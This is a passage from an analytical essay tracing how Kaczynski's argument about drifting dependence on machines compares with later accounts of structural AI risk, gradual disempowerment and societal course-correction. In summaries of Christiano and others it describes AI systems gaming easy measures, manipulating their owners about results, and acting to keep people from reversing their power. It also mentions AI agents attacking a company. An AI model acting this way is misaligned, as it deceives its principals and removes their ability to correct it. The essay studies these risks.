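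The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29 is even further from relinquishment. It covers internal controls, external auditors and board oversight, and it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company could follow it fully and still build any system it wanted. By early October, the companies had accepted some outside scrutiny and a few temporary halts but had not agreed to give up any line of AI research permanently. Even a much longer pause on new models would not stop people from handing more decisions to existing ones.

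## How the dependence argument compares with present arguments about structural risk

OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its agents attacked another company. When a hospital or a bank hands decisions to a program that works well, no such event gives anyone a reason to stop. If people lose control that way, researchers would call it a structural risk, meaning one that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors rather than from a single accident or malicious act.

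The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Most people at the time divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. In misuse, somebody uses AI to do wrong, for instance by faking a video for political ends. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, and on one person or machine whose better behavior would have prevented it. But changing one actor's behavior often leaves the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a comparison with an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set off the slide.

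Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn the crisis of 1914 into a general war. The trains ran as their builders intended, and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

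Technology can change people's incentives in this way. AI that could find hidden missile submarines might push a purely defensive government to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Incentives can also change how people use technology. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian it had detected early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

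The Uber crash was an accident, but incentives helped cause it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that defining structural risks as those whose structural causes are especially important would give the category vague boundaries. It is probably better to treat incentives as part of the explanation for most harms, and a larger part for some than for others.

### The drift as a structural risk

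The dependence argument explains how machines gain control almost entirely through incentives. Kaczynski's machines don't malfunction, nobody has to misuse them, and they gain control without a takeover or a deliberate handover. The passage Joy reprinted therefore described a structural risk more than twenty years before Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about such risks.

The passage does not mention the pressure on people who would rather not take part, so it seems that anyone willing to accept worse results could decline. Kaczynski discussed rivalry only later, in his advice to revolutionaries. He wrote in paragraph 191 that each side in a conflict wants technological power to gain an advantage over the other. In paragraph 195 he mocked Americans who answered every proposal to slow down by warning that the Japanese would get ahead. Joy reprinted neither paragraph. Rivalry explains why people who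 can see where the drift toward dependence is leading may still be unable to escape it on their own.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe were more hopeful. They thought governments could change the incentives by acting together, and cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Kaczynski believed that all such arrangements eventually break down. The United States left the missile treaty in 2002, after thirty years, but the Montreal Protocol is still in force.

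### Christiano on goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, proposed a different mechanism for the drift in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first part of the post describes a gradual failure, which he called "going out with a whimper." He doubted that a malicious AI would suddenly defeat humanity.

Machine learning works by trying many possibilities and keeping those that score well, so it can pursue any goal that people can measure quickly. If someone wants Bob to vote for Alice, a program can test different messages to see which work. This kind of trial and error can't help Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice, because there is no quick measure of whether her victory would bring about the society he wants. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of task.

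For example, suppose a city wants to reduce crime. With invented numbers, 1,000 crimes take place in a year and victims report 60 percent of them, so the police receive 600 reports. One program prevents 100 crimes, which reduces reports to 540. Another prevents no crimes but makes reporting so tedious that victims report only 45 percent, which reduces reports to 450. If the city keeps whichever program produces fewer reports, it will choose the second one.

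People would notice such failures at first, and would choose better measures or forbid the worst tricks. Christiano thought that as the system grew more complex, these corrections would become too hard for human reasoning and would need trial and error, guided by yet another measure. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulated them into believing they had succeeded. Because people really would be getting richer for a while, they might never all agree that something had gone wrong. Countries that slowed down would fall behind.

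In paragraph 173, Kaczynski assumed that machine decisions would be better. Christiano gave a reason to expect the decisions to get worse by people's own standards even while every measure improved. His account also differs from Langdon Winner's "reverse adaptation," in which people adjust their aims to suit their tools. In Christiano's account, people may keep their aims but lose the ability to see that nobody is meeting them.

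Bureaucracies and companies have long manipulated their own statistics, and civilization has survived. Christiano's scenario therefore depends on how much worse machine learning makes the problem. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* accepts that goals are easier to pursue when they are easy to measure, but questions whether the scenario is likely enough to worry about. Christiano did not estimate how quickly the gap would widen or how long people could keep fixing their measures.

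In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that people might eventually be unable to reverse the changes, both because they would have no other options and because the system could stop them. Kaczynski relied only on the first reason. The second requires systems that act to protect their position, which paragraph 173 does not assume. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that the most likely dangerous future is one in which very few people understand the most important domains.

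### Critch on production that no one steers

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) centered the argument on competition. In his story, software that helps managers run their companies works so well that they automate most of their own jobs, and companies that hold back begin to fall behind. The most automated companies start trading mainly with one another, because they can agree on deals faster. Within a few years they have replaced nearly all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

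The companies sell people many goods at very low prices. Their own boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just appeasing it. Lawyers can't easily show harm, because antitrust law judges companies largely by what consumers pay and receive. Eventually the companies use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

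Critch then retold the story with the engineers automating their jobs before the managers do, and again with banks that adapt to the automated companies instead of being bypassed by them. The story ends the same way each time. He called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to run its course no matter who carries out which step. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. Similarly, if a company refused to automate, another would take its place and the economy would keep going in the same direction.

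In the third version, some people ask their governments to shut down the automated companies, but the governments can't do so without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive. Kaczynski had written that turning the machines off would amount to suicide, as if humanity would make that choice together. Critch noticed that dependence also gives the machines human defenders, so a country might be unable to switch them off even if most of its citizens could manage without them.

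The story is weakest in its account of the owners. If each company's software faithfully served its shareholders, they would presumably not want it to use up the air they breathe. One answer is that each owner gains from his own company's output and suffers only a small part of the damage, as with ordinary pollution. Critch's answer was that the software's real objectives are opaque and came from training that rewarded productivity. His story combines competition with AI systems whose objectives differ slightly from their owners', and it would be less convincing with only one. He therefore recommended both reducing competitive pressure and giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside.

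Critch later estimated a 50 percent chance of human extinction through this kind of gradual loss of control, including a 40 percent chance of it happening between 2030 and 2040. This estimate is a personal judgment and can't be derived from the story of the automated companies.

### Enfeeblement and accumulating damage

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) sorts the dangers of AI into four groups: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. It describes the race as an environmental or structural cause. Competition leads companies to hand over more and more work to AI, and as problems become faster and more complex, people turn to AI to deal with them. In what the paper calls enfeeblement, people then have less reason to learn difficult skills and eventually lose the knowledge they would need to run society themselves.

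Enfeeblement is deskilling on the scale of a whole society. An organization whose staff have forgotten how to do something can usually hire people who learned it elsewhere. A society in which everyone has lost the skill would have to reconstruct it from books and recordings. This makes the drift into dependence harder to reverse than paragraph 173 suggests.

Enfeeblement has since become part of a standard definition. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks described by other researchers, includes a category called "loss of human agency and autonomy." It covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and may become "cognitively enfeebled" as a result. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses nearly the same definition. One participant suspected that people would lose control because millions of AI agents would interact in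 unforeseen ways. Another put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if things continue as they are and 5 percent with practical precautions, arguing that cheap controls seldom address gradual disempowerment. These individual comments don't show what the experts believe as a group.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed the concept of accumulative risk, in contrast to a decisive risk such as a sudden takeover. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists the harms in Kasirzadeh's main scenario: manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, declining trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. No single harm would destroy a society, but together they would weaken its institutions until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

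Kasirzadeh's argument has less in common with Kaczynski's than the other arguments do. The harms she describes need not come from machines that make better decisions, and her scenario ends in collapse, whereas in his the machines keep everything running. But the two dangers could make each other worse. A society that could no longer operate its power grid or hospitals by hand would be much easier to push into collapse.

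### Gradual disempowerment

The most detailed modern account is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025). It starts from the question of why large institutions serve people at all. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on people's work and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate influence, and that it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI replaced people in most roles, institutions would lose much of their reason to serve them, even if nobody had decided to harm anyone.

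People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because thousands of strangers earn money by growing, shipping and brewing it. Customers can pay for it mainly because they earn money too. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and about 60 percent of national income has gone to labor for over a century. If AI did most of the work, consumers would no longer get most of their money from wages, and companies would have less reason to make what consumers want.

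Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why employers would switch from people to AI. Competition pushes them to, and they can copy an AI system at once, while a person needs years of training. Governments also impose minimum wages and social security contributions on human labor but few comparable costs on AI. The switch could speed itself up, because if students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, and employers who can't find enough people will then need AI.

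People could stay rich during this process and still lose influence, because AI systems would control a growing share of a much larger economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford land, energy and other necessities, as Moravec predicted. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that people are safe, but a theory that fits both rising and falling wages is also hard to test.

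Ownership might protect people if everyone held a share of the machines. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that owning capital is not enough to keep power when the economy grows very quickly. England's landed aristocrats were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, and they lost power to entrepreneurs. But many of them remained comfortable for generations, so their history supports the prediction of relative disempowerment much better than that of absolute disempowerment.

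Cultural beliefs, habits and stories have always needed people to spread them. An idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited how harmful an idea could become. AI systems can now write, choose and pass on cultural material, and they may increasingly do so for other AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideas could then spread because machines reproduce them easily, whether or not the ideas are good for people.

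Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behavior in models from other companies. This is weak evidence of a culture without people, because people did most of the spreading and companies now adjust their products to keep the character from returning. But the example does show that a pattern of behavior can pass from one machine to another without anyone planning it.

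They compare people's possible future to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who produce more elaborate art than before and reach a wider audience, yet have little influence over the states they live in. A lively human culture could likewise survive within a larger one that it no longer controlled. Opting out could also become difficult, much as people today can hardly deal with a court without a lawyer.

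Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" deals with taxes, and Davidson and colleagues' work on coups deals with soldiers who might refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues add that politicians might ask AI systems what laws to propose, how to write them and what existing law says. If the laws became too complex for people to understand without AI, citizens would still have elections and a right to appeal, but they would need AI to use either.

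### How the losses could reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that damage can spread among the three systems through the same connections that might be expected to contain it. A government can tax companies that replace their workers, and voters can replace a government that neglects them. But the tobacco industry used its money to influence both legislation and public attitudes to smoking, and companies that profit from replacing people would have similar reasons to seek political and cultural support.

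Even a sensible remedy can shift the problem to another area. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it solves poverty, but citizens now depend on the government for their living, and the government no longer depends on their work for its revenue. Their fair treatment would depend more on politics while AI was weakening their political influence too. Giving the state more power to regulate AI-made culture would carry a similar risk.

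Kulveit and colleagues don't calculate how strong these effects are, and their conclusion depends on it. Suppose people lose *a* points of political influence for every point of economic influence they lose, and *b* points of economic influence for every point of political influence. If *a* × *b* is less than 1, the economic loss eventually settles at

total economic loss = first loss ÷ (1 − *a* × *b*)

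With a first loss of 10 points, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4, the total loss is 12.5 points, only a quarter more than without feedback. With *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.9, each round of losses is larger than the one before, and the process stops only when people have no influence left. Their examples make it plausible that *a* and *b* are above zero, but a permanent loss of all influence requires much stronger feedback, unless the separate pressures on each system are enough to cause it on their own. Jedlička objects that they leave out feedback in the other direction, from people who resist.

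Kulveit and colleagues propose starting with measurements, such as AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue, though they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps because everyone who obeys them gives up some profit. They propose AI delegates as well, which would represent people's interests at machine speed. This might work, but it relies on more delegation to protect people from the effects of delegation, so people would need a way to judge whether the delegates were doing well. They admit that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

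Some later arguments are very close to the one in paragraph 173. According to Jedlička, Krook (2025) predicts a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy as people outsource their decisions, until they reach a tipping point and lose control of society to AI systems that nobody has challenged.

### The arguments side by side

The table follows the order of Kaczynski's argument and gives the main changes that later writers made to it.

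| Part of the argument | Kaczynski, 1995 | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Why people delegate | Machine decisions bring better results | The results are better on goals that people can measure (Christiano), and those who refuse fall behind (Critch) |
| How delegation spreads | People let machines make more and more decisions | Changes in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another (Kulveit and colleagues) |
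| Why people can't take over again | The decisions become too complex | People also lose their skills (Hendrycks and colleagues) |
| Why they can't switch the machines off | It would amount to suicide | Companies and the people who depend on them would also fight it (Critch) |
| How it ends | Machines are in effective control, and nobody can guess what they will do | Institutions stop serving people because they no longer need them (Kulveit and colleagues) |

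Kaczynski anticipated the outline in the middle column, including the point that the process can become irreversible without any dramatic event. He also came close to the central idea of *Gradual Disempowerment* in paragraphs 143 and 144 of the manifesto, which Joy did not reprint. He argued there that human nature had always limited what a society could do to its members. People who were pushed too far rebelled, fell ill or stopped working properly, and their society broke down or lost out to a more efficient one. He expected drugs, psychological techniques and genetic engineering to remove this limit by changing people until they could endure whatever the system required.

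Kulveit and colleagues likewise believe that societies have had to treat people tolerably because they needed people to function. In their account, technology removes this limit on mistreatment by making people unnecessary. This is more plausible, because replacing a worker with a program is much easier than redesigning human nature.

The largest addition concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the danger would remain even if every system obeyed its user, because obedient systems can serve competing companies and governments and together produce a result that none of their owners would have chosen.

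Later writers dropped Kaczynski's psychology. He called the pursuit of goals through one's own effort the "power process," and thought that a man who could have anything by wishing for it would become bored and then depressed. He needed this theory to explain why comfortable people in a well-run society would still be badly off. Kulveit and colleagues don't need it, because they think people who have lost their influence may eventually lose their comforts too. They also think humanity would suffer an enormous loss if it could no longer direct its resources toward its own ends, even if everyone lived as well as today. *The AI risk repository* retains a trace of the older concern, since it includes people "losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life trajectory."

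The modern writers also dropped Kaczynski's program and want to keep the technology but change the institutions around it. Kaczynski wanted revolutionaries to increase the stresses on industrial society until it broke down, then destroy the factories and burn the technical books so that nobody could rebuild it. He admitted that many people would die if the breakdown was sudden. Both sides agree that no country can solve the problem alone. Kaczynski wanted the industrial system attacked in every nation at about the same time, because otherwise dictators might dominate the world. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination, since countries that limited AI to protect their citizens' influence could fall behind those that didn't.

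### Influence or resemblance

The modern accounts are related to one another. Critch names Zwetsloot, Dafoe and the blogger Scott Alexander among the earlier thinkers who had looked beyond individual agents. Alexander had described an "ascended economy" of companies that run without people. Kulveit and colleagues discuss Alexander, Christiano, Critch and Kasirzadeh.

There is much less evidence that any of them drew on Joy or Kaczynski. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites neither man, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't mention them. Christiano remarked that none of the concerns in his post were novel, but he didn't say where he had come across them. Missing citations prove little, since a researcher who had learned something from a murderer's manifesto might prefer not to say so, and short essays and blog posts often name few sources.

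The account of enfeeblement by Hendrycks and colleagues most closely resembles paragraph 173. In both, problems grow more complex, machines grow more intelligent, and people end up no longer in effective control. This similarity makes influence more plausible than it is for Critch's story, but people can also arrive at the same argument independently.

Some of the similarity could come from older books. Jedlička cites Winner's *Autonomous Technology* in his critique of gradual disempowerment. He and Kulveit's team both cite a 2015 article by Dafoe on technological determinism, a subject that Ellul and Winner had debated decades earlier. The idea of dependence on machines appears even earlier in E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops," in which people live underground and rely for everything on a machine that none of them understands as a whole.

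## The objection that societies correct course

Every account of a drift into dependence assumes that people won't change course before it is too late. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, challenged this assumption on April 13, 2000, in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They accepted that Joy had seen real dangers ahead, but thought he saw no way to control them because he looked at technology in isolation from society. They argued that governments, courts, markets and protest movements slow technologies down or redirect them, so society and technology keep changing each other.

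They were objecting to something close to technological determinism, the view that society adapts to technology. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who wrote that the hand mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam mill one with the industrial capitalist. In a weaker version, society also influences technology, but technology's momentum matters more. Joy held at most this weaker version, since he thought people could still decide to stop.

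### Reactors and crops

In the 1950s, futurists expected nuclear reactors to become small and cheap enough for every house to have one. Brown and Duguid argued that environmentalists, regulators, treaties and worried neighbors of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl slowed nuclear power to a crawl.

The slowdown lasted, and reactors' share of the world's electricity fell from about 17 percent in 2000 to about 9 percent in 2024. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. But protest was only part of the cause. American utilities were already canceling orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and construction costs had risen sharply. Society may also have restrained the wrong technology. Coal plants supplied much of the power that reactors might have, and their air pollution kills far more people than reactors do.

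The slowdown was also neither universal nor permanent. China had three reactors in 2000 and has more than fifty today. In 2024 the owner of Three Mile Island agreed to restart the undamaged reactor there and sell its power to Microsoft.

Brown and Duguid considered genetically modified crops an even clearer example. A year earlier the technology had looked unstoppable, but then Cargill faced protests over its patents, Monsanto suspended research on sterile seeds, and consumers organized boycotts. Joy had reported that more than half of the world's soybeans and a third of its corn already contained genes from other organisms. Those are probably the American shares, since modified soybeans covered only about a third of the world's soybean land.

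Farmers planted about 44 million hectares of genetically modified crops in 2000 and more than 200 million in 2024. The European Union grows almost none, although its livestock eat imported modified soy. Sterile seeds never reached the market. Opponents also held back golden rice, which contains added vitamin A and which Joy thought was probably a good thing. A Philippine court revoked the rice's permit in 2024.

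Public pressure therefore influenced which crops farmers grew, and where, without stopping the technology. This fits Brown and Duguid's theory but gives little reassurance about replicators, because a country that refused to build one could still suffer if its neighbor did. With machine dependence, by contrast, a country that kept people in charge of its hospitals would benefit even if others did not do the same.

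### Counting to a million

Brown and Duguid accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million," that is, of assuming that once someone has taken the first step, the rest are trivial. Joy's argument went from genetic engineering to a worldwide plague, from computer simulations to runaway nanotechnology, and from peptides that copy themselves to a species of robots. He wrote that once an intelligent robot exists, it is "only a small step to a robot species."

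The objection is sound, because small doubts add up. If a forecast needs eight steps and each has an 80 percent chance of happening, the chance that all eight happen is only about 17 percent (0.8⁸). But the objection works better against gray goo than against the dependence argument, which relies on people continuing to do what they already do, not on a series of difficult inventions.

Their warning about following a single trend to its end applies to both. Futurists of the 1990s thought cheap communication would replace big companies with markets and make distance irrelevant. Instead, companies merged, and the people who built the Internet crowded into Silicon Valley. Paragraph 173 of the manifesto similarly follows delegation to its end and leaves out what else people might do along the way.

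Brown and Duguid also thought Joy's warning might help prevent the future it described. They argued that Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would outgrow food, and H. G. Wells, who feared that technology would crush society, had each helped prevent the future he described by alerting people to it.

Malthus is a doubtful example of a warning that led society to correct course. Victorian campaigners for contraception did name their organization after him, but most of the farmers who bought better seed and fertilizer just wanted bigger harvests. A better example is the chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that the world would run short of wheat unless chemists learned to make fertilizer from the nitrogen in the air. By 1913 a German factory was doing it. A few specialists could solve the problem Crookes described and sell the solution, but nobody can fix a drift into dependence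 on machines that way.

The idea also makes warnings hard to judge afterward, as with the Year 2000 problem. It can defeat itself too, because if people believed that society always corrects course, fewer of them would work to correct it.

### The forecasts about intelligent machines

Joy's forecast of an intelligent robot by 2030 assumed that computing power would increase a millionfold in 30 years, or double about 20 times, once every 18 months. Hardware has roughly kept up with that pace. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, very roughly a million times as many as a personal computer could in 2000, although it costs as much as a car.

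Brown and Duguid thought such machines were much further off. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that without learning, simple common sense would stay out of reach "for a long time to come." They considered computer science about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's learning, language, common sense or social skills.

They identified the right obstacle, since most of the later progress came from machines that learn. One test of common sense asks what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58 percent right, little better than guessing. By about 2020, language models scored around 90 percent. Some researchers suspected that the models exploited patterns in the wording, but today's models also explain jokes, write working programs and follow vague instructions.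 The forecast was not exactly wrong, since twenty years may count as a long time, but it was a poor reason to call worries about robotics premature.

A five-year-old still learns far more efficiently than a language model. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, while a child of five has heard perhaps a few tens of millions of words. Brown and Duguid also wrote that artificial life would be no threat to society until it could do things like survive a committee meeting or engineer a cartel. Economists reported in 2020 that simple pricing programs, learning by trial and error in a simulated market, settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating or being instructed to collude. Machines can apparently do some of the social things Brown and Duguid listed without taking part in a society.

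The date Joy forecast for an intelligent robot is still a few years away. Machines still handle words better than objects. Moravec observed much the same in the 1980s, when he wrote that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match one-year-olds at seeing and moving. No robot comes close to building another robot without human help. But the dependence argument requires only software, and Joy was more accurate about software than his critics were. They were more accurate about nanotechnology, which they expected to take decades to become useful.

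### Lanier on bad software and responsibility

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought bad software would save people from the machines Joy feared. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), he described software as brittle, meaning it breaks before it bends. His old laptop had taken an hour to index its files, and a much faster one now took all night. One reason is that the work often grows faster than the amount of data. If a program compares every file with every other, ten times as many files require about a hundred times as many comparisons, so a computer ten times as fast still takes ten times as long.

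Lanier expected computers to create so much maintenance work that the Earth would become "a planet of helpdesks." He doubted that computers would become brilliant engineers, since he saw no sign of it in fifty years of software. Brown and Duguid made the same kind of extrapolation, and both extrapolations failed because engineers stopped trying to write every rule by hand and trained programs on examples instead.

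Brittle software was little protection against dependence. In Lanier's own example, Americans borrowed money they didn't need because simple credit-rating programs rewarded it. He thought people were making themselves stupid so that the software would seem smart. The programs had power over people's lives without being intelligent, and people adapted to them, as Winner's "reverse adaptation" would predict.

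His more lasting point was about responsibility. "There is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility," he wrote, and he called treating technology as autonomous the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy. If managers believe that nobody can resist automation, they won't try. But Kaczynski could have accepted much of this, because paragraph 173 describes people abdicating responsibility. People who drifted into dependence on machines would still be responsible for it, but that wouldn't enable them to escape it.

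Lanier's own fear was that the very rich would buy near immortality and become almost a separate species. He expected bad software to keep such treatments expensive, so although it protected humanity as a whole, it could also widen the gap between the richest people and everyone else.

### Dyson and the gene-splicing moratorium

The physicist Freeman Dyson debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001. Joy took an extreme precautionary position, and the organizers asked Dyson to take an extreme libertarian one to make the debate interesting. Dyson's account, "The Future Needs Us!", appeared in The New York Review of Books in February 2003. He agreed that the dangers were real, but he thought Joy had ignored how well biologists had handled those in their own field.

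When biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, Maxine Singer, Paul Berg and others called for a halt until someone had assessed the dangers. Laboratories around the world stopped such experiments for ten months, by Dyson's count, while scientists worked out guidelines at two international conferences. The guidelines prohibited the most dangerous experiments and required containment for others. Dyson knew of no serious health hazard from the work in the 25 years that followed.

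This is a better example than reactors or crops, because the scientists stopped before anyone got hurt. But few laboratories could do the work, nobody was selling a product, and the halt lasted less than a year. The dangers also turned out smaller than many had feared, so the safety record doesn't show how much harm the rules prevented.

Dyson also defended the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had violated, because it at least gave other countries legal grounds to complain. He attributed the convention partly to luck, since the biologist Matthew Meselson happened to be a neighbor and friend of Henry Kissinger. Meselson persuaded Kissinger that the United States should abandon its biological weapons program, and Kissinger persuaded Nixon. If the correction depended on a chance friendship, people can hardly count on it happening every time.

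Dyson answered Joy's proposal to limit knowledge by quoting John Milton's *Areopagitica* of 1644, which opposed the licensing of books. Milton accepted that books could do terrible harm, as he had reason to in an age of religious wars. But he wanted the authorities to punish them only "thereafter," once they had done some damage. Dyson thought the same should hold for experiments. The gene-splicing moratorium did not follow this rule, since biologists banned experiments before any had done damage. Dyson would presumably answer that the biologists acted voluntarily, while Joy wanted authorities to control knowledge. Milton's rule also assumes that people can still act after the damage. A lethal replicator might not leave them the chance, and a slow drift into dependence on machines might never produce an obvious moment to act.

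### Jedlička's social mechanisms

In August 2026 the philosopher Petr Jedlička raised the same objection to the new theories of gradual disempowerment. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team count only feedback that makes the danger worse. They describe a society sliding toward catastrophe with hardly any opposition, which he finds implausible because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance.

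Jedlička begins with how people interpret events. If enough customers believe that a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, if workers blame AI for layoffs, they may demand limits on it whether or not it took their jobs. People who agree on what is happening can organize. Jedlička mentions the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also notes that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than earlier workers were.

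His older examples are the Luddites and the English farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. He admits their direct impact was often short-lived. These cases show that people resist new machines, but the textile industry mechanized anyway.

He also expects resistance to provoke opposition. People whose living depends on AI might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" against those who lost their jobs or autonomy to it. Similarly, in Critch's story, the people who depend on automated companies defend them.

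Early institutional choices can also be hard to reverse, as when a British law of 1846 settled which railway gauge the country would use. Institutions also differ between countries. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labor and welfare policies may soften the shock of lost jobs, while China's government can control both the technology and what people hear about it. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be global and uniform.

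His last group of mechanisms is psychological. In a 2026 study he cites, children within days formed strong bonds with robots that couldn't speak. People who grow attached to machines may defend them. Others may feel that machines are taking away their freedom and try to win it back, a response psychologists call reactance.

Several of these mechanisms could deepen dependence as easily as reverse it. Lock-in makes a bad choice harder to undo, and attachment gives people a reason not to try. Jedlička accepts this and claims only that the future will branch. He also warns against survivorship bias, because societies that escaped earlier traps may not escape one set by machines more intelligent than people.

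He calls one possible scenario the "social singularity," in which people respond so strongly to the expected arrival of superhuman AI that they change how it develops, or prevent it. This is Brown and Duguid's idea of a self-defeating warning on a larger scale. But the response might also fail, and a government that crushed a revolt against AI could entrench the existing order for decades.

### Competition, erosion and leverage

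Allan Dafoe, who later helped introduce the idea of structural risk, argued in 2015 that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending on the scale. At a small scale, people make choices about technology and could have chosen differently. Over longer periods, military and economic competition can force societies along the same path regardless of what they prefer. For example, Japan's rulers tightly controlled gun making for two centuries while the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a modern army within a few decades.

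Competition also explains why some of the corrections in this debate lasted. Germany could close its reactors and pay more for electricity without facing ruin, and European farmers who couldn't plant modified crops still had subsidies. A bank that gave lending decisions back to people when a machine made them better might lose its customers. A regulator could prevent this by making every bank do the same, but armies have no such regulator.

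Kaczynski expected barriers to a technology to weaken over time while the technology itself lasted. He thought limits on genetic engineering would fail because most people would see uses such as curing disease as obviously good. Doctors now treat some inherited diseases by editing patients' genes, but the barrier to making babies from edited embryos has held fairly well so far, even though the method is widely known. When He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had made such babies, other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Technology doesn't always last either. American and European companies built so few nuclear reactors for so long that they lost much of their skill, which is one reason their recent projects ran years late.

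A more serious difficulty is that people can correct a society's course only while they have leverage. Boycotts work because companies want customers' money, and strikes work because employers need workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both, and Jedlička notes that they also expect AI-enhanced security forces to prevent a revolution.

The feedback example from the previous section shows why this matters. With the stronger of its invented numbers, each round of lost influence was 1.08 times as large as the one before (1.2 × 0.9). Now suppose resistance prevents a share r of each later loss:

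next loss = last loss × 1.08 × (1 − r)

If r is 0.3, an initial loss of 10 points out of 100 grows to about 41 and stops. Jedlička would then be right that leaving out resistance changes the whole result. But if resistance weakens as people lose influence, so that r is 0.3 times the share of influence they have left, each round's loss shrinks for about 25 rounds, until people have lost three quarters of their influence. The losses then grow until no influence remains. For most of that time, anyone watching would conclude that society was correcting course.

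### What would decide the question

Kaczynski never denied that people react to visible harm, so a pause after an accident does little to refute his argument. This applies to the pause in 2026, when developers suspended some of their work on AI after their systems had caused trouble. Phasing out a product that has a good substitute doesn't refute his argument either, because people become as dependent on the substitute as they were on the original.

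Fossil fuels are a closer test, because whole economies depend on them and the harm builds up slowly. After decades of warnings, governments subsidized alternatives until solar power became cheap, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 60 percent higher in 2024 than in 1990. Both sides can cite this case, because society did respond, but slowly and mostly by adopting another technology.

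A decisive case would involve a machine that makes important decisions well, users who would lose money or power by giving it up, rivals who keep it, and no disaster that forces a change. If people took those decisions back anyway and kept them for decades, Brown and Duguid's view would have passed a test that the cases of reactors and crops did not provide. If most citizens plainly wanted the decisions back and no government they elected could return them, the evidence would favor Kaczynski's view.

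## Evidence of growing dependence on AI

No country has yet tried to take important decisions back from AI on a large scale, so nobody knows how the drift toward dependence on machines that Kaczynski described would end, but researchers can study its earlier steps. Software companies have the most data on delegation to AI because their tools record who or what wrote each change. Hospitals have some of the best data on skill because they already count what doctors find.

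### How much work people hand over

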